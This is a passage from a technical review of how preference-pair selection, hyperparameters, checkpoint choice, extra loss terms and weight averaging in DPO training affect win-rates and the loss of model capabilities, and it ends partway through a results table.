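$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta(y^{(m)}\mid x), \qquad \text{gap} = \beta\,\big|g(y_1) - g(y_2)\big|$$

A prompt has high entropy when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. Muldrew and colleagues expected the policy's preferences to be wrong more often on such prompts. Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, prompts that lead to long responses also tend to have high entropy.

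The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio $g$, so a large gap between two responses' rewards means that training has already shifted the policy toward one of them. If the judge prefers the other, DPO makes a large correction. It weights the pair by $\sigma(\text{gap})$ when the implicit rewards and the judge rank the responses differently, and by $\sigma(-\text{gap})$ when they agree. For a gap of 2, these weights are 0.88 and 0.12, compared with 0.5 for no gap.

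Whether large gaps help therefore depends on how often the policy ranks the two responses in the wrong order. If it does so half the time, the average weight is 0.5, the same as with no gap. If it does so only 20% of the time, the average falls to 0.27, and the policy learns less from the selected pairs than from pairs with no gap.

This may explain why Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, found that APL did well in the first round on Llama-2-7B but later did worse than choosing pairs at random. They suggest that the policy's preferences had become more accurate by then, so large gaps mostly marked pairs it already ordered correctly.

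Muldrew and colleagues' original results were more favorable. They trained two models of about 0.8 billion parameters, with nine seeds and GPT-4 as the judge. On film reviews, selecting by the gap alone raised the win-rate from 76% to 82% with 256 labels, but only from 88% to 90% with 768. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the win-rate from 56% to 60% with 512 labels. They did not test capability. Oh and colleagues used at least 10,000 labels per run, so a method designed to save labels could help less.

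Lin and colleagues proposed a different selector, which calculates how each response's implicit reward would change with the model's weights and picks the pairs that differ most from those already labelled. On three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, it produced higher average rewards than random choice or APL. However, the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, and the evaluation included no capability benchmark. Lin and colleagues also say that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models.

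### APL against random choice

APL is slow because it generates and scores many candidates that it then discards. In Oh and colleagues' tests on an H200 GPU, one cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 180.9 seconds with APL, about 20 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random selection. The extra computation might be worth it if human experts supplied the labels, but an automatic judge's labels are cheap.

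APL did not produce higher win-rates in return. Oh and colleagues compared APL with random selection on 27 combinations of judge, dataset and policy, with three seeds each. APL had the higher average win-rate in only ten. In six of those ten, one random-selection run appears to have collapsed, and in the other four APL led by two percentage points or less. Random selection sometimes led by much more. For example, with GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win-rate of 85% with random selection and 66% with APL.

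The capability results are less clear. The table shows every combination in which a run seems to have collapsed, plus Qwen3-1.7B with DeBERTa on harmlessness. The last two columns are inferred from the published means and standard deviations, with the same arithmetic as for the judges.

| Data | Judge and policy | Change, random choice | Change, APL | Collapsed seeds, random choice | Collapsed seeds, APL |
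|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | −11.54 | −0.88 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa, Qwen3-1.7B | −5.33 | −2.07 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | −12.35 | −0.39 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver-7B, Gemma-2B | −9.55 | +0.06 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | +1.11 | −9.42 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | −10.44 | −0.68 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
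| UltraFeedback | Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | −9.44 | −9.50 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork, Gemma-2B | −9.63 | −9.40 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On harmlessness, APL seems to reduce the loss of accuracy. With DeBERTa as the judge, all three policies lost less accuracy under APL than under random choice, and their win-rates were between 96% and 98%. On UltraFeedback, as many runs seem to have collapsed under APL as under random choice. With DeBERTa and Llama-3.2-3B, the averages are consistent with two APL seeds that gained about 1.5 points of accuracy and a third that lost about 31 and had a win-rate near 5%.

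### Why three seeds cannot settle the question

Oh and colleagues write in their abstract that APL "fails to mitigate this capability collapse". They later suggest that APL may reduce variance in fragile settings, and give Gemma-2B on harmlessness as the main example. They describe the benefit as far smaller for Llama-3.2-3B, but in their own results with DeBERTa the difference is 10.7 points for Llama, close to Gemma's 12.0.

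The data are too sparse to support either conclusion. Each harmlessness combination with a collapse had one collapsed run out of six, and all three of these runs used random selection. If the selection method made no difference, each collapsed run would have a 50% chance of being a random-selection run, so all three would be random-selection runs about 12% of the time.

Across all the experiments, an estimated six of 81 random-selection runs collapsed, compared with three of 81 APL runs. If both methods had the same underlying collapse rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. If the true rates were 6 in 81 and 3 in 81, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require roughly 600 runs with each method.

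The Qwen3-1.7B result with DeBERTa is more interesting because no seed collapsed under either method. The 3.3-point difference has a p-value of about 0.04 in a t-test. But with 27 comparisons, we would expect one such result by chance, so the experiment needs to be repeated with more seeds.

Even a real benefit might come from weaker training rather than better pairs. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, APL's win-rates were 3 to 19 points lower than random selection's on all three policies, and its accuracy was 0.2 to 1.1 points higher. A policy that had learned less would show the same pattern. If the policy already ordered most of APL's large-gap pairs correctly, those pairs would have carried little weight in the updates, although the AdamW optimizer may have partly offset this. Measuring the KL divergence of the released checkpoints would show whether the APL policies stayed closer to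 their starting point. If they did, a random-selection run with fewer updates might preserve accuracy just as well with a fraction of the compute.

### BALIGN: choosing pairs to protect capability

APL was designed to reduce the number of labels needed. Kim and colleagues designed BALIGN to preserve the model's capabilities when training on a fixed dataset. BALIGN gives each labelled pair three risk scores and keeps the pairs with the lowest total.

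**Reference margin.** This score compares how probable the starting model finds the two responses, averaged per token:

$$\Delta p = \frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

$$s_{p} = \alpha\max(0,-\Delta p) + (1-\alpha)\max(0,\Delta p)$$

A large positive margin means that the starting model already favors the chosen response. Every pair starts with the same loss, so DPO still updates the weights on such a pair, even though the model learns little from it. A large negative margin means that training has to reverse a strong preference. Kim and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a positive margin counts three times as much as a negative one of the same size.

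**Length difference.** With $\Delta\ell = |y_w| - |y_l|$ in tokens, the score is

$$s_{\ell} = \gamma\max(0,-\Delta\ell) + (1-\gamma)\max(0,\Delta\ell)$$

A policy's preference margin can widen just because the two responses differ in length. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01, the margin grows by $200 \times 0.01 - 100 \times 0.01 = 1$, even though the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. For Llama, $\gamma$ is 0.5, so only the size of the difference matters.

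**Similarity to general text.** The third score, $s_\tau$, measures how much the vocabulary of the prompt and chosen response overlaps with that of a sample from general capability datasets. It is the average cosine similarity between the texts' word-frequency vectors, which give more weight to rare words. Kim and colleagues argue that training on pairs with a similar vocabulary changes the same model weights that general skills use, so it can interfere with those skills.

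BALIGN rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 and adds them:

$$s = \tilde s_{p} + \tilde s_{\ell} + \lambda\,\tilde s_{\tau}$$

#### Testing each score separately

Kim and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF pairs by one score at a time, divided them into five equal groups, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group. Each cell shows the benchmark accuracy lost, then the ranking accuracy gained on held-out pairs, both in points.

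| Group | Sorted by reference margin | Sorted by length difference | Sorted by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08; 3.33 | 0.38; 3.20 | 0.95; 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37; 3.46 | 0.82; 2.95 | 1.43; 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52; 4.02 | 1.77; 2.26 | 0.73; 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84; 3.33 | 1.35; 3.20 | 0.84; 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48; 1.75 | 2.19; 3.12 | 0.85; 1.67 |

This is the best evidence that the choice of pairs matters, because every group had the same number of pairs. Training on the fifth with the most extreme reference margins lowered the score by 3.48 points and produced the smallest gain in ranking accuracy in that column, while training on the fifth with the smallest margins barely lowered it. A developer could therefore remove only the most extreme fifth, a much milder change than discarding 95% of the data.

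Accuracy fell by about the same amount in the groups with the most and least similar pairs, which doesn't support the idea that overlapping vocabulary causes forgetting. However, the more similar pairs produced smaller gains in ranking accuracy.

Each result is a single figure with no spread over seeds, and a comparison with another run suggests that the noise may be considerable. Training on one of the groups sorted by reference margin, each with a fifth of the data, lowered the model's score by 1.06 points on average. Training the same model on a random 5% of the helpfulness pairs lowered it by 2.09 points, about twice the loss with a quarter as many pairs. The group test may have used a different mix of HH-RLHF pairs, but variation between runs could also explain the difference.

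#### How much of the benefit comes from training less

In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues kept 5% of the data. For helpfulness, this cut the number of pairs from 43,835 to about 2,200 and the number of updates from about 1,030 to about 50. Any method that discards this much data also reduces how much preference training the model receives. Training on a random selection of the same size shows how much of the benefit comes from that reduction.

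| Model and data | Loss, all pairs | Loss, random 5% | Loss, BALIGN 5% | Share of the saving that random choice also achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 5.42 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 2.31 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 58% |

For Llama on harmlessness, BALIGN reduced the loss by 4.49 points compared with training on all the pairs. Choosing pairs at random reduced it by 4.34 points, so only 0.15 points of the reduction can be credited to BALIGN's way of choosing them.

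BALIGN's remaining advantage over random choice is between 0.15 and 1.23 points, and much of it comes from a few programming problems. On Llama helpfulness, where the advantage is largest, BALIGN solved nine more of HumanEval's 164 problems than random choice did, which accounts for about 1.1 of the 1.23 points. In the two Qwen settings, four or five HumanEval problems account for most of the difference. The GSM8K results are more encouraging, since BALIGN scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher than random choice in all four settings. It scored lower on IFEval in three of the four.

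The comparison also gave BALIGN one advantage over random choice, which has no settings to tune. Kim and colleagues chose BALIGN's settings with a grid search on held-out questions, including some from the same benchmarks they used for the final test.

BALIGN raised ranking accuracy by 3.4 to 10.8 points, compared with 1.9 to 7.0 for a random 5% of the pairs, and in every setting it did slightly better than training on all the pairs. This better result on alignment is harder to interpret, because ranking accuracy can rise while a policy's own responses get worse, and Kim and colleagues did not measure win-rates.

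#### Other selectors at the same dose

Kim and colleagues tested nine other selectors with the same 5% budget. They compared each of these selectors, and BALIGN, with random choice in four settings. Random choice preserved more accuracy in 29 of the 40 comparisons. Many of the selectors were designed for supervised fine-tuning, so the result does not mean they fail at that task.

Three of the nine methods were designed for preference data, and all three lost more accuracy than random selection in every setting. Selective DPO, one of the three, lost 5.18 points on Llama helpfulness and 5.41 on harmlessness, about as much as training on all the data, although it used only 5% of it.

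Equal numbers of pairs can therefore have very different effects. Selective DPO also raised ranking accuracy more than random selection did (5.6 points versus 3.2 on Llama helpfulness), so its pairs probably moved the policy further. Plotting benchmark accuracy against KL divergence would show whether its pairs did more harm for the same amount of change in the policy or just changed the policy more.

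### Removing difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model to learn from. To measure difficulty, they split the dataset in half, train a model on each half with DPO, and calculate each model's loss on the other half. They do this for three random splits and average each pair's losses. Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss and trains on them from easiest to hardest.

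The difficult pairs do not seem to be mainly labelling errors, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. Larger models could use more of the data, and the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. That test measured only win-rates, so it does not show how filtering affects a larger model's capability.

Filtering raised win-rates considerably. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win-rate of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B was 15.1% after ordinary DPO and 27.1% after Selective DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 18.2% and 24.9%. The ordinary DPO figures come from the SimPO experiments, which used all the pairs, so the number of training pairs also differs in this comparison.

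Accuracy in mathematics was lower than after ordinary DPO for all four models tested:

| GSM8K accuracy | Before | Ordinary DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

Mistral lost 26 points, even though its win-rate was higher than with any other method in the comparison. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. The filter removes many mathematical questions because they are often difficult, and the policy often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the scoring program did not accept. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised accuracy back to 28.6%. This fits the first explanation, but the additional data could also have restored the expected format. Rescoring the saved responses with a more tolerant rule would show how much of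 the loss came from formatting.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later found a smaller loss in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. After they trained Mistral-7B with Selective DPO, it scored 28.5% on GSM8K, compared with 38.5% before training and 30.5% after ordinary DPO. Their GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that they tested 200 questions and that the standard error is about three points. Together, the two studies show that filtering by difficulty does not reliably protect mathematical ability, but the size of the harm differs between them.

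### Choosing pairs by margin or similarity

Clear pairs can also be selected by their margin, an estimate of how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. Deng and colleagues proposed BeeS in 2025, which combines the policy's implicit reward margin with the margins of outside reward models and keeps pairs on which they agree. Kim and colleagues found that, as with Selective DPO, training on the 5% of pairs BeeS selected reduced accuracy more than training on a random 5% in all four settings. The losses were 3.54 and 3.00 points for Llama, and 1.24 and 1.13 for Qwen.

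These results don't necessarily contradict BALIGN, which prefers pairs with small margins. BALIGN's reference margin measures how much more likely the starting model is to write one response than the other, whereas BeeS uses estimates of which response is better. A pair can have a clear winner that the starting model was no more likely to write than the loser. Both criteria would favor such a pair, but no experiment here tested selecting for pairs of this kind.

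Larger quality gaps between paired responses seem to raise win-rates. Pang and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three levels. Win-rates fell as the difference got smaller. Every level had the same number of pairs, so the amount of data does not explain this.

#### The case for keeping small-margin pairs

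Pang and colleagues argue that DPO is the wrong way to use small-margin pairs, but that their chosen responses are still worth learning from. Their method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, then with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses in the other 7,387 pairs. The fine-tuning step raises the chosen response's probability directly, so it avoids likelihood displacement.

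The results below are for two fine-tuned models. Their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win-rates use GPT-4.1 as the judge, so they are not comparable with the win-rates that Gao and colleagues reported using a different judge.

| Model and method | Win-rate | GSM8K | Mean of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 3.7 | 47.5 | 58.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 9.4 | 52.5 | 62.1 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 52.5 | 62.1 |
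| MixDPO | 14.4 | 54.0 | 62.8 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 2.4 | 38.5 | 55.8 |
| Ordinary DPO | 5.1 | 30.5 | 56.8 |
| Selective DPO | 3.9 | 28.5 | 56.1 |
| MixDPO | 7.7 | 38.5 | 59.0 |

On Mistral, MixDPO avoided the loss in mathematics that ordinary DPO caused and also had a higher win-rate. The supervised step may explain this, regardless of how MixDPO selects its pairs. Applying the same step to 7,387 randomly chosen responses would test that.

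The method is also sensitive to its threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered Llama's win-rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, below that of ordinary DPO. Swapping the hardest 10% of pairs with the next hardest 10% lowered the win-rate to 8.7%. MixDPO's advantage did not carry over to the Arena-Hard prompts, where Llama's win-rate was 16.6% with MixDPO and 20.4% with ordinary DPO.

#### Filtering by CHES score

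Removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores is a natural remedy for likelihood displacement. Pang and colleagues tried it on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, and found that both the raw and the length-controlled win-rates fell:

| Pairs kept | Length-controlled win-rate | Raw win-rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 11.9 |

Displacement is often benign in general instruction following, so the filter may have removed useful pairs there. Training on fewer pairs could also have lowered the win-rate, and the experiment had no random subset of the same size for comparison. There are no reported benchmark accuracies for the filtered models, so it is unclear whether CHES filtering protects capability. Calculating the scores took 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, longer than the 40 minutes it took to train on the whole dataset. The filter is easier to justify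 when training has produced the opposite of the intended behavior, as in the refusal experiments by Razin and colleagues.

### Testing a selector against random choice

Before adopting a selection method, a developer should compare it with random selection over many seeds, using the same starting model, number of pairs, number of updates and learning rate for both. Each random-selection seed should draw a new subset so that one lucky or unlucky subset doesn't decide the result. An outside judge should measure the win-rate, and the capability tests should include written answers.

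The developer should also record each run's KL divergence from the starting policy. If the selector preserves more accuracy but leaves the policy closer to its starting point, the developer should next compare it with a run trained on randomly chosen pairs and stopped at the same divergence. A selector is useful only if it gives a higher win-rate for the same loss of accuracy, or a smaller loss of accuracy for the same win-rate.

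The number of seeds needed to detect a benefit depends on its size. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a one-point difference with 80% probability takes about 17 runs per method. BALIGN's advantage over random choice was smaller than one point in three of its four settings. A developer who cannot do that many runs should start with a random subset and use the time saved to run more seeds.

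## Setting, stopping and repairing a training run

Few ways of choosing preference pairs beat random choice, so developers who want to protect accuracy need other controls. They can adjust the settings before a run, decide which checkpoint to keep, add terms to the loss, or change the weights after training. Any of these can preserve accuracy just by making the policy learn less, so it matters how much each one lowers the win-rate.

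### Learning rate and β

Poor settings can make a model worse after DPO than before it. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and β, and rated their chat responses on the Elo scale. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination scored 295 points above the worst, enough to win about 84.5% of comparisons. The best combination was only 176 points above the supervised fine-tuned starting model, so the worst was about 119 points below the starting model and would lose about two-thirds of comparisons with it.

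Settings that work for a small model may not suit a larger one. The best learning rate for chat quality fell as model size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but the ranking of settings could change sharply between neighbouring sizes and also changed with the preference dataset. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was the least useful for tuning. Two judges disagreed on how to rank nine settings for that model, but ranked them almost identically for every model of 1.7 billion parameters or more.

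A lower learning rate does not always protect accuracy. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best rate was $4 \times 10^{-7}$ for chat benchmarks and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, five times higher, for seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. DPO on this dataset may have taught skills that those tests measure. Rankings of the settings also differed across the seven tests, with an average rank correlation between −0.10 and 0.27 depending on model size. Developers therefore need to decide which skills matter before tuning.

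The effect of β is harder to predict because a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy but also shrinks the updates. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, compared DPO at three values of β with their own method, MMPO, which increases the combined probability of both responses in a pair but gives more weight to the chosen one. They trained four models for five passes over about 73,000 pairs. The table shows two DPO checkpoints for each model, with the win-rate against the starting model followed by the mean accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

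| Model | DPO learning rate | Checkpoint with the highest win-rate | Checkpoint with the highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 16.3%; 32.8% | 6.2%; 33.1% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 71.8%; 35.0% | 57.1%; 36.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 51.5%; 43.7% | 46.6%; 47.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 64.5%; 57.4% | 64.0%; 59.2% |

For the 360-million-parameter model, DPO with β = 0.01 reached a win-rate of 71.8% after one pass, higher than MMPO's best of 67.5%, but its accuracy at that point was 1.5 points lower than MMPO's. Random guessing would score about 29% on the ten tests, so the 1.5-point gap is about a fifth of the MMPO model's margin above chance. For the largest model, however, DPO's best checkpoints beat MMPO's on both measures.

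Najafi and Fyshe chose β and the learning rates by reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs with a positive preference margin. This led them to use β = 0.01, the smallest value they tried, for every model. The two models with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ had the lowest DPO win-rates. Selecting by reward accuracy may therefore favor aggressive settings whether or not they improve the policy's own responses.

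#### A dense sweep of β

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three 7-billion-parameter base models at 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1, with 200 steps per run and four pairs per step. Pollanen measured logic by the difference in average log-probability per token between right and wrong answers. For LLaMA-2, this logic score correlated at −0.91 with the preference margin across the 13 values. A developer who chose β for the largest margin would have tended to pick the models with the worst logic scores.

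The logic score behind this striking correlation rests on only three questions. Pollanen also describes LLaMA-2's score as nearly flat across the sweep, so the correlation may reflect very small changes. For Mistral, the correlation was +0.27, and the score was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 but slightly negative at 0.009, which looks more like noise than a narrow range of good settings. At β = 0.010, Mistral's average score was +0.04, although the model preferred the wrong answer to two of the three questions.

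Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure towards the preferences, whereas the standard reading is that it weakens that pressure. Pollanen's reading could still fit a run of only 200 steps, in which the larger updates from a larger β may move the policy further. KL divergences for the 13 models would show which reading fits.

Another experiment tested whether lowering β repairs earlier damage. Pollanen trained Mistral either for 200 steps at β = 0.01, or for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the logic score averaged +0.29 with the first schedule and −0.12 with the second (p = 0.032). The second schedule also had twice as many updates, so additional training could explain the lower score. A control with 400 steps at β = 0.01 would separate the effect of extra training from that of starting at 0.02. Until someone runs it, returning to an earlier checkpoint is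 safer than relying on a lower β to undo the damage.

#### A separate β for each pair

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β for every pair during training. The method estimates how well policies trained with a slightly smaller or larger β would separate the two responses, then moves β in whichever direction would separate them better. It reuses probabilities that DPO already computes, so it needs no additional model runs.

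On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO raised the length-controlled win-rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 46.4%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary DPO. The DPO figure comes from the SimPO experiments, in which the same DPO model lost 18.9 points on GSM8K. The main results for ε-DPO are all chat scores, so they do not show whether it lost more or less accuracy in mathematics than DPO did.

### When to stop

More training can make a policy worse even by the preferences it is supposed to learn. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tracked DPO and two related methods on a summarization task, using GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The win-rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, following a curve of the same form as the one Gao and colleagues found for gold reward in reinforcement learning.

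Most runs with a loose constraint reached their best win-rate within the first quarter of one pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less affected. These experiments measured summary quality, not benchmark accuracy.

Further training passes can undo an early gain. In Najafi and Fyshe's experiments with β = 0.01, the 360-million-parameter model's DPO win-rate fell from 71.8% after one pass to 53.2% after five, and Llama-3.2-1B's fell from about 44.7% to 11.8%.

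#### Signals that choose badly

Validation loss is easy to log, but it is a poor guide to when to stop. Mahadik and colleagues scored each choice of settings from 0 for the best available to 1 for the worst. The settings with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62 for chat quality and 0.50 for the tests with fixed answers. At 0.6 billion parameters, they gave the worst chat quality of any settings. This is partly because the DPO loss depends on β, but the loss also ranked settings unreliably when β was fixed.

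A positive log-ratio for the chosen response, $g(y_w)$, can be a better sign of a good checkpoint than the margin or ranking accuracy. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reported this result across 16 DPO configurations tested on simulated customer-service tasks. One configuration lowered the banking score to 0.01, and another damaged performance on airline and retail tasks.

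This test does not suit a policy whose starting model has already learned to imitate the chosen responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* explains that the average of $g(y_w)$ is then approximately $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which cannot be positive. In its experiments, the win-rate at first improved as this average fell. Requiring a positive value would mean rejecting those improvements.

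#### A rule for choosing a checkpoint

A better rule uses win-rate and accuracy together:

1. Before training, set the largest loss of accuracy that is acceptable, both on average and on each important test.
2. Save checkpoints often, especially during the first quarter of the first pass.
3. At each checkpoint, measure accuracy and the win-rate under a judge that took no part in training.
4. Reject a checkpoint unless the whole 90% interval for its change in accuracy lies above the limit.
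5. Choose the highest win-rate among the remaining checkpoints. If an earlier one is within sampling error of it, choose the earlier one.
6. Test the chosen checkpoint on new prompts and questions, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high.

In this invented example, the developer accepts a loss of two points on average and four points in mathematics. Each win-rate is based on 805 prompts, and each average change in accuracy on 2,000 questions.

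| Step | Training judge | Outside judge | Mean accuracy change (90% interval) | Mathematics change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.66 | 0.57 | −0.2 (−1.1 to +0.7) | −0.5 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 0.64 | −0.6 (−1.6 to +0.4) | −1.0 |
| 450 | 0.88 | 0.65 | −1.5 (−2.6 to −0.4) | −7.0 |
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.58 | −4.8 (−6.2 to −3.4) | −16.0 |

The rule selects step 300, provided its mathematics interval also lies above −4. The training judge alone would have selected step 600, after the policy had lost nearly five points on average. The outside judge alone would have selected step 450, but step 450's one-point lead over step 300 is within sampling error, and the policy has a large loss in mathematics there.

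Developers can save computation by dropping poor settings early. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after 20% to 30% of training was already a useful guide to the final ranking. The remaining runs still need monitoring to the end, since generation can collapse late in training.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint can sometimes rescue a run. Lin and colleagues describe collapses during proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The warning signs were shorter responses, incomplete sentences and a sudden fall in reward. They went back three iterations, reset the network that estimates future reward, and trained it for one iteration before updating the policy again. Training still tended to collapse after another 10 to 20 iterations, but it reached a much higher reward first.

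### Extra terms in the loss

Adding a supervised term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the DPO loss directly raises the probability of the chosen response, which counteracts likelihood displacement on the training pairs. It does not directly protect tasks that those pairs don't cover. Yuan's policy lost 30 points on routing even though its loss included this term.

Adding a supervised term can considerably reduce the gain in win-rate. In the SimPO experiments, the methods with such a term preserved most of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy in mathematics, but their win-rates rose at least nine points less than DPO's. The methods also differed in other ways, so the supervised term may not account for the whole gap.

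Adding a supervised term to DPO also has a theoretical justification. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, explain that it can guarantee a policy competitive with any policy that the data cover well. The guarantee requires access to either the model that wrote the responses or a base model whose likely responses that model is also reasonably likely to produce. Developers often have neither, for example when they train a small model on UltraFeedback responses written by GPT-4.

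#### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive penalizes a fall in the chosen response's probability but does not push that probability above its starting value. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta - \lambda\max(0,\,-g(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

In the earlier example of displacement, the chosen response's log-probability fell by 10 while the margin grew to 30, so the ordinary DPO loss fell to 0.05 at β = 0.1. With $\lambda = 5$, the quantity in square brackets becomes $30 - 50 = -20$, and the loss rises to 2.13. The policy can no longer reduce its loss by making both responses much less likely.

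The DPO-Positive penalty is zero when the chosen response is at least as likely as it was before training, so in that case it should not directly lower the win-rate. It may lower the win-rate more when the starting model already imitates the chosen responses, because in the summarization experiments better output came with some drop in the probability of those responses. Like the supervised term, DPO-Positive applies only to the training pairs and does not train the policy to preserve unrelated skills. Neither term directly removes the shared hidden-state shift that can make a policy repeat one token.

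#### Replaying other data

Replay protects a wider range of skills by mixing earlier training data into preference optimization. InstructGPT used a version called PPO-ptx, which adds the log-probability of pretraining text to the reinforcement-learning objective:

$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the weight of the pretraining text. Replaying this text restored InstructGPT's SQuADv2 score, and Ouyang and colleagues reported that it did not reduce labelers' preference for the model's outputs.

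Lin and colleagues found more limited benefits from replaying up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data. Replay gave a better trade-off than weight averaging between reward and reading comprehension, but a worse one for common-sense questions and translation. Even the largest replay set contained well under 1% of the model's pretraining data, so it may have included too few examples of some skills. Replay also increases the cost of training, and many developers do not have the original pretraining data.

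### Averaging weights after training

Weight averaging combines the models from before and after preference training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\theta$ is the trained policy. The second form shows that averaging keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the change in every weight. Averaging requires no further training, so a developer can build several averages from one run and apply the selection rule to them as additional checkpoints.

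Lin and colleagues tested this on an instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B. In each of ten iterations, the policy generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 HH-RLHF prompts and then trained on the highest-reward response to each. Reading comprehension and translation declined throughout, while accuracy on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell.

Averaging gave the best trade-off between capability and reward in nearly every comparison with early stopping, penalties on changes in the weights, LoRA, a penalty for moving away from the starting model's predictions, and a moving average kept during training. All of these methods reduced the loss of capability but also reduced the reward. In separate PPO experiments, averaging also did better than increasing the KL penalty.

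#### Different ratios for different layers

Lin and colleagues then divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and performance on the language tests. They attribute this to early layers representing features useful for many tasks, such as word meanings. The two models may have learned different versions of these features, and the averaged model can use both.

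This led to heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which gives each group its own ratio. The method keeps the mean ratio at a chosen $\alpha$ and adjusts the individual ratios so that the averaged model assigns high probability to about 2,000 high-reward responses from the trained policy. Three groups worked better than six or nine. With more groups, the ratios fitted the reward more closely and reading comprehension fell.

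The researchers also applied HMA to two publicly released 7-billion-parameter models that had already been through DPO. The win-rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Win-rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense (accuracy) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
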